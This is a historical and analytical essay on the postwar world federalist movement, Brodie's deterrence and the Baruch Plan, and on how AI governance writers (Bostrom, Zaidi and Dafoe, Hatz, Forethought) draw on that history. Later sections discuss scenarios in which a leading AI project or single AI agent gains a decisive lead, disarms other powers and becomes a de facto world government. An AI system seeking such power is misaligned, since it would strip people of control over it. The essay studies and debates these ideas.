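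The federalists replied, as Cranston and Bowles had to Streit's followers, that governments exist for people who do not get along. They had some scholarly support. K. C. Wheare, an authority on federal government cited by Yoder, argued that a shared race, religion or nationality matters much less to a lasting federation than a desire to unite for economic, military or political reasons. But neither Washington nor Moscow had that desire. Niebuhr had the stronger argument here, because Cranston explained why enemies might need a common government but not how they would come to agree on one.

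### Brodie's alternative

The strategist Bernard Brodie offered a way to avoid atomic war that did not depend on agreement. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a book he edited, he reasoned that no defense could reliably stop every atomic bomb, and that a few could ruin a country. An aggressor would therefore hesitate if it expected the victim to strike back. Brodie argued that the United States should make sure its forces could retaliate even after a surprise attack, and that their main purpose would become preventing wars rather than winning them. He also thought that having more bombs than an enemy would matter much less once both sides had enough.

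Deterrence was politically much easier than federation. A government could adopt it without giving up sovereignty or waiting for a treaty. Judging by the polls of 1945, many Americans were already inclined to believe in it.

Einstein (1950), in *Arms Can Bring No Security*, called security through national armament "a disastrous illusion". He was attacking the belief that the United States could achieve decisive superiority and intimidate any opponent. Brodie's argument for deterrence did not depend on superiority, so Einstein's criticism only partly applied to it. The more serious problem was that deterrence has to work in every crisis and false alarm. Governments also built more bombs than deterrence required. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, atomic stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

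FAS's *One World or None* (2007), an introduction to a 1946 book by Einstein and other scientists, states that the world does not need a world government to deal with nuclear dangers. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, which is consistent with that view but could also be due to luck. The introduction also notes that none of the book's contributors foresaw the division of the world into two blocs.

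### Why the movement declined

The Cold War is the usual explanation for the federalists' failure. Wittner writes in *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* (Teaching Social Studies) that it made even limited steps impossible, citing the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan and Truman's early 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Soviet refusal explains the failure abroad very well, since it came first and no federation of all the great powers could do without Moscow. But it is a poor explanation for the movement's decline in the United States, because the UWF more than doubled its membership in the two years after its founding, when the deadlock was already public.

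The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 came near the movement's peak, weeks before the House hearings on its resolution. By the federalists' reasoning, the test should have helped them, because American cities would soon be in danger. But it also left the United States with less to bargain with. The Americans could no longer offer to give up a monopoly on atomic weapons, as they could in 1946, but only a lead, which Truman chose to extend. The test did not immediately drive many members away.

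The United States had joined the Atlantic alliance that April. The treaty gave politicians a way to reject isolation while keeping American sovereignty, and it committed the country to the rivalry with the Soviet Union that the world federalists wanted to end. The federalists found most of their congressional sponsors after the signing, so if the treaty hurt them, it did so slowly. Streit's Atlantic Union movement benefited more directly. It had the support of Senator Estes Kefauver and Representative Walter Judd, and its competing resolution divided the internationalists in Congress. But competition between the two movements cannot explain the federalists' later collapse. In 1952 the UWF unanimously accepted the Atlantic Union movement's offer to work together, and it kept shrinking.

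The Korean War, which began in June 1950, better explains why state legislatures withdrew resolutions in 1951. Americans were now fighting a state that Moscow armed, and the federalists were proposing to put Moscow and Washington under one government. The Truman administration's attitude had also changed. In January 1946 Truman had told Congress that the UN was only a beginning and must develop rapidly. In August 1950 Francis Russell, a State Department official, told a UWF meeting in Washington that the Soviet Union had never intended to join a federation that a believer in democracy could accept.

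Anticommunist attacks on the UWF began before the Korean War. In February 1950, witnesses from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the Dames of the Loyal Legion and several other patriotic societies told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the UWF was subversive. That year Joseph Kamp, a prolific anticommunist pamphleteer, published *We Must Abolish These United States*, which listed the members of Congress who had supported the UWF. The accusation was strange, because the Communist Party opposed world government as a "reactionary Utopia" and Moscow radio had called Cord Meyer the fig leaf of American imperialism. It still made membership risky. A California high school teacher won more than $50,000 in damages in 1953 after a radio broadcast called her a communist because of her ties to the UWF, but most members would not have wanted to risk being accused.

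The attacks also cost the UWF its allies. The Junior Chamber of Commerce had backed it in 1949, but a few years later the Chamber's branch in Hagerstown, Maryland, agreed to sponsor a UWF play and then withdrew under pressure from the American Legion. When a Legion official challenged Norman Cousins, who had become the UWF's president in 1952, Cousins said his real flag was the American one. He added that he had spoken at a Communist-front conference in 1949 only because the State Department had asked him to present its anticommunist case.

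Yoder sees this kind of answer as the UWF's real mistake. He accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, but he argues that the organization diluted its case until it was asking Americans to support the UN as a way to restrain the Soviet Union. The UWF blamed nationalism for war, yet it defended itself by being patriotic. It barred communists from membership, and its 1956 platform supported the self-determination of peoples and a halt to communist expansion. For Yoder, the change is symbolized by Meyer, who joined the CIA in 1951 and passed its money to the National Student Association and other left-liberal groups.

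Meyer's career explains little, since Cranston had already replaced him as president by 1950. The charge of dilution is more plausible, because the UWF lost most of its members between 1951 and 1956, while it was changing its message. But membership had also become dangerous by then, so it is unclear from the dates which did more harm. Cousins said in 1969 that the UWF "was strongest when its message was purest", but it was also strongest before the Korean War and the Senate hearings. And the UWF was growing fast in its early years, when it already supported the UN. Whatever their effect at home, neither the attacks on the UWF nor its change of message could have altered Stalin's 1945 decision to build a bomb.

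## How writers on AI use this history

Writers on AI are far more interested in the Soviet atomic bomb and the failure of the Baruch Plan than in the United World Federalists. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made an argument very similar to the federalists', though his starts from dangerous technology in general rather than from war.

### Bostrom's version of the argument

Bostrom defined his main concept, the singleton, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. All of them would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

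The UWF's limited federation is a doubtful example of a singleton, because its members would have kept control of their own economies and most of their laws. The Chicago committee's republic comes closer. Bostrom calls the League and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, but Baruch's atomic authority, whose penalties no state could have vetoed, would have gone further than either in its one field. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. But many of those societies grew by conquest, so the trend gives little support to the federalists' hope that states would join by choice.

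In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or only moderately harmful, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing grave crimes, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation Bostrom means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Einstein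 suggested in 1945 that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, which is far above Bostrom's threshold for deaths.

The federalists began with the absence of common law between states. Bostrom begins there too, but adds the weakness of law inside states. His best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Disaster could happen there without any rivalry between governments, because somebody in almost every large city might be willing to use such a bomb. He also considers technologies with hidden dangers, and cases like climate change, in which millions of slightly harmful acts add up.

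The next step in the federalists' argument, that rival armies lead to war, corresponds to a case Bostrom calls "safe first strike", in which a technology gives powerful states strong reasons to attack first. The federalists thought that sovereignty would lead to war whatever the weapons. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that some future weapon might make peace unstable. He notes that many strategists credit the stability of the later Cold War to forces that could survive a first strike, especially missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and warheads more fragile, Brodie's alternative to world government might not have worked.

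Bostrom shares the federalists' doubts about treaties and has decades more evidence to support them. Governments achieved only limited disarmament despite wide agreement that nuclear war was a danger. He argues that negotiations can take decades, while a new technology might give only days of warning, so the capacity to respond may have to exist beforehand.

Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than the federalists' in that he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He offers it as one reason for stronger global governance, to be weighed against others, and he wants that governance only for the highest-stakes problems, much as the minimalists did. But his conclusion is also more extreme. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be enough, which the UWF would have rejected. If bombs were easy to make, states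 would also have to monitor everyone, and he imagines citizens wearing cameras and microphones around their necks. The federalists at Montreux asked for police who could arrest individuals, which is a much smaller power.

Bostrom does not explain how rival states would agree to any of this, and he openly acknowledges that his paper says little about the difficulties. The federalists did not explain it either, and they were less open about the omission.

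### What he makes of the 1940s

In a brief 2019 account of the period, Bostrom writes that many of the Manhattan Project's scientists favored international control after the war but that their views "carried little weight". This is true of the outcome, but it understates their influence on American policy. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants wrote most of the report that became the basis of the American offer, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the same events that technical experts have significant power to shape proposals.

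Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) draws a rough analogy between the American atomic monopoly and a project with an overwhelming lead in AI. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarizes the argument that the United States could have threatened a nuclear first strike to stop the Soviet program, or used its monopoly to bring about a global authority with sole control of the bomb. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann supported the first option, and the Baruch Plan was a version of the second. Russell's public position between 1945 and 1947 was more conditional than this suggests. He would have threatened war to make Moscow accept international control, and he expected Moscow to give in.

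Neither course was as feasible as the analogy implies. The United States had only a handful of bombs in early 1946, so it would have had to build many more before it could carry out such a threat. Dialogue Review attributes Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan to the likelihood that his side would be outvoted, but if Gromyko was right, Stalin would have built his bomb under any voting rules.

The analogy is more useful for thinking about restraint. States hesitate to risk everything, conspirators fear one another, and conquest takes lives and money. An AI system acting as a single agent might face few of these obstacles. Bostrom therefore asks why a country with a temporary advantage did not take over the world, whereas the federalists asked how countries could be persuaded to share power.

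### If a world government went bad

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objects that Bostrom looks harder for new advantages of global governance than for new drawbacks. He also doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he has never seen data showing such a trend. The lack of past data cannot refute a hypothesis about something nobody has invented yet, but it is a good reply to anyone who says the danger is already visible in the record. Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, because equally extreme cases may support less governance.

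One such case is slow decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to become rigid with age, while industries with many competing firms keep innovating. A world government would have no outside competitors to overtake it. Hanson doesn't claim to know whether it would rot, and some of his evidence is mixed. For instance, older firms grow more slowly but don't seem to die at a higher rate.

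Tyranny is a more familiar fear, and Einstein admitted to it in 1945. *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that a world government would reduce the risk from war, pandemics and new technology, but argues that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom made a similar point in 2005. When one state fails today, its people can leave, other states can intervene, and better-run societies offer an example, but a bad singleton would remove all of these corrections. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* emphasizes emigration, which lets people reject a government without winning an election.

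The federalists' designs did not deal with this well. The Chicago draft had a Tribune of the People and limits on presidents, but it was not designed to guard against modern surveillance, and Einstein wanted to forbid secession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes a further objection, going back to Rousseau, that creating a world government might do more harm than the government could ever undo. Russell's proposed ultimatum is a good example of this danger.

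*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. By contrast, *Are Competing Nation States Already in Lock-in* argues that people who fear permanent tyranny overlook how permanent the present system is, in which states keep developing dangerous weapons because their rivals do, and changes in their citizens' values have barely affected this. This fairly describes the arms race after 1946. But competing states have sometimes limited their weapons, whereas a world dictatorship with no rivals would have little reason to limit its power. Anyone choosing between the two dangers has to guess how likely each one is, because the history of the 1940s doesn't provide a probability for either.

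In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of AI, nuclear war and other disasters could lead people to accept a tyrannical world state, and he recalled the atomic scientists' slogan "one world or none". The federalists hoped that fear would unite the world, but although most Americans took the danger of atomic war seriously in 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union both went on building bombs. Niebuhr's explanation was that people fear a particular enemy more than a common danger, which suggests that fear is at least as likely to strengthen national governments as to create a world government. Thiel's warning would be more convincing if one government or company already had the means to impose its rule.

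### Nuclear history as a case study

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of international control with AI in mind. They drew nine lessons from the period 1943 to 1951, relying mostly on other historians' research. They found that radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances, that supporters will have different motives, and that backing from people who think in terms of national power may be crucial. They expect secrecy, public opinion and technical experts to influence the debate, and governments to muddle through with short-term aims and poor information. Their last two lessons are that agreement is hard to reach and that attempts at cooperation carry strategic and political risks.

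The federalists' record supports some of these lessons better than others. The movement clearly had supporters with different motives, since both the Young Democrats and the Young Republicans backed it. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect the public sphere to have a powerful impact, but the federalists won polls and referendums without changing national policy. In the autumn of 1945, public opinion may have mattered more as an obstacle, since most Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb.

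Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have only one case, and that a single large shock might have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and made decisions rather than rely on the outcome. The advice is sound, though it is slightly at odds with their judgment that the failure had more than enough causes. They also list ways in which AI, as they saw it in 2021, differs from atomic energy.

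| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Knowledge | Basic science widely known, technology secret | International and largely public |
| Economic use | Uncertain value, few sites | Already a major technology, used worldwide |
| Danger | Easy to understand, and shown in two cities | Subtler, and perhaps not visible before rules are needed |
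| Accidents | Probably easier to manage | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Easier | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can reliably strike back | No obvious limit |
| Great powers | Recent allies with incompatible systems and little knowledge of each other | Less directly opposed, and better informed about each other |

Most of these differences make international control of AI look harder. The last one may make it easier, although relations between governments can change much faster than a technology's properties.

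For the federalists' argument, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the military value of having more. Brodie could offer deterrence as a substitute for world government because extra bombs added little once both sides could retaliate. If greater AI capability keeps adding military advantage, a country in second place may never feel safe, and deterrence will be a less reliable substitute. That would strengthen the case for a common authority but also give the leading country more reason to refuse one.

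The seven proposals that Zaidi and Dafoe summarize, from the physicist Niels Bohr's in 1944 to Gromyko's in 1946, all came from scientists, officials or governments, and none came from the federalists. The wider literature has the same emphasis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Its account of the early years covers the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts at secrecy, Bohr's appeals, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, but does not mention the federalists. Hatz found the works by searching academic databases and the web for AI together with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then checking reference lists. That search could easily miss a study of world federalism, so the review shows what the nuclear literature emphasizes, not that nobody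 has studied the movement for its bearing on AI.

Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons against critics who say the two are too different. Hatz's main finding is that many authors use the analogy to borrow concepts, to learn what would not work, and to open ambitious proposals to discussion, none of which requires close similarity. The first and last uses are fairly safe, but learning what would not work is riskier because a policy that failed in 1946 might have failed for reasons peculiar to Stalin and the early Cold War.

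### Was the trouble a late plan, or Henry Wallace?

The dates do not support the view that the scientists failed because they had no plan ready when the bombing of Hiroshima opened a brief opportunity for reform. Zaidi and Dafoe record that Bohr took his concerns to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August, and they list a September 1944 memorandum on international control by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science. Outside government, Streit had published a draft constitution in 1939.

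These people had plans, but they did not agree on one, and wartime secrecy kept the atomic proposals from the public. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not appear until seven months after Hiroshima, and the Chicago committee did not finish its constitution until July 1947. An earlier plan might have saved time in Washington, but it would still have needed the consent of Stalin, who was already building a bomb. Preparing AI policy before a crisis is sensible, but the 1940s are weak evidence that preparation would be enough.

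The dates also make it hard to blame Henry Wallace for the movement's collapse. Wallace, the former commerce secretary who had criticized Baruch's approach, ran for president in 1948 for the new Progressive Party, and his defeat supposedly discredited world government along with him. But Connecticut's voters overwhelmingly endorsed world federation in the same election, and the UWF kept gaining members and sponsors in Congress into 1949. Wallace's campaign may still have made cooperation with Moscow harder to defend later.

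### The new proposals and the powers they seek

In June 2024, *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* called for an international answer to what it described as a reckless, winner-take-all race between states. The name is an odd choice, because Baruch asked the Soviet Union to reveal its resources before the United States gave up much, and Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as Hatz reports, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), also in Hatz's review, go back instead to the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

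Other proposals that Hatz describes are much less ambitious than a world federation. "Chips for Peace", by O'Keefe (2024), would have member states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and limit non-members' access to essential inputs such as computer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose something closer to Brodie's nuclear deterrence than to the world government Einstein wanted. They would rely on states' ability to sabotage one another's AI infrastructure, which they hope would deter any state from trying to dominate the rest.

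The federalists at Montreux wanted a world government with its own courts, army and revenue. "Chips for Peace" also proposes controlling a dangerous technology at its source, but it relies on national governments to regulate, and its main sanction is withholding supplies. Such a plan requires far less of governments, so they may be more willing to accept it. It would also leave them free to go back on their commitments, which is the weakness federalists saw in every league.

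Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build it quickly went on to superintelligence, that project might gain such a lead that it became a world government in practice. It might automate the economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. In this scenario a world government would result from control of the technology, whereas the federalists wanted to create one in order to control the bomb.

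All of this depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. The atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and Hatz cites Ord's (2022) argument that even security like that at Los Alamos would not stop key ideas about AI from leaking, so rivals would stay close behind. Forethought acknowledges the uncertainty and offers its recommendations tentatively. It thinks the possibility of such progress strengthens the case for a project run by governments rather than a company, and by several governments rather than one, so that no single leader could use it to seize power.

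On this view, those governments should be democracies, which makes the plan resemble Streit's union. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept a global vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Its other argument is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, whereas going on to include all eight billion multiplies it by less than a hundred. This may be a reasonable way to measure the diversity of views in a government, but it is a poor answer to people who are left out, as more than half of humanity would have been under Streit's plan.

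Streit and the Chicago committee both tied seats to population, but Forethought would give each country a fixed share of votes, weighted so that small states do not get far more votes per person than the United States. With AGI, a country whose votes depended on population might rapidly add digital citizens, or children raised by robots, and outvote the others. Forethought recognizes that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion over time, and it would make the whole arrangement temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate, on the model of the satellite organization Intelsat. Einstein wanted membership to be permanent from the start.

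Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought warns that they might otherwise steal the AI or attack the project. In 1947, Einstein also had to reassure the Soviet Union about his proposed partial world government, but he could offer open membership on equal terms. Forethought would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, so its coalition would have to reassure China or Russia while offering them less say than Einstein offered the Soviet Union.
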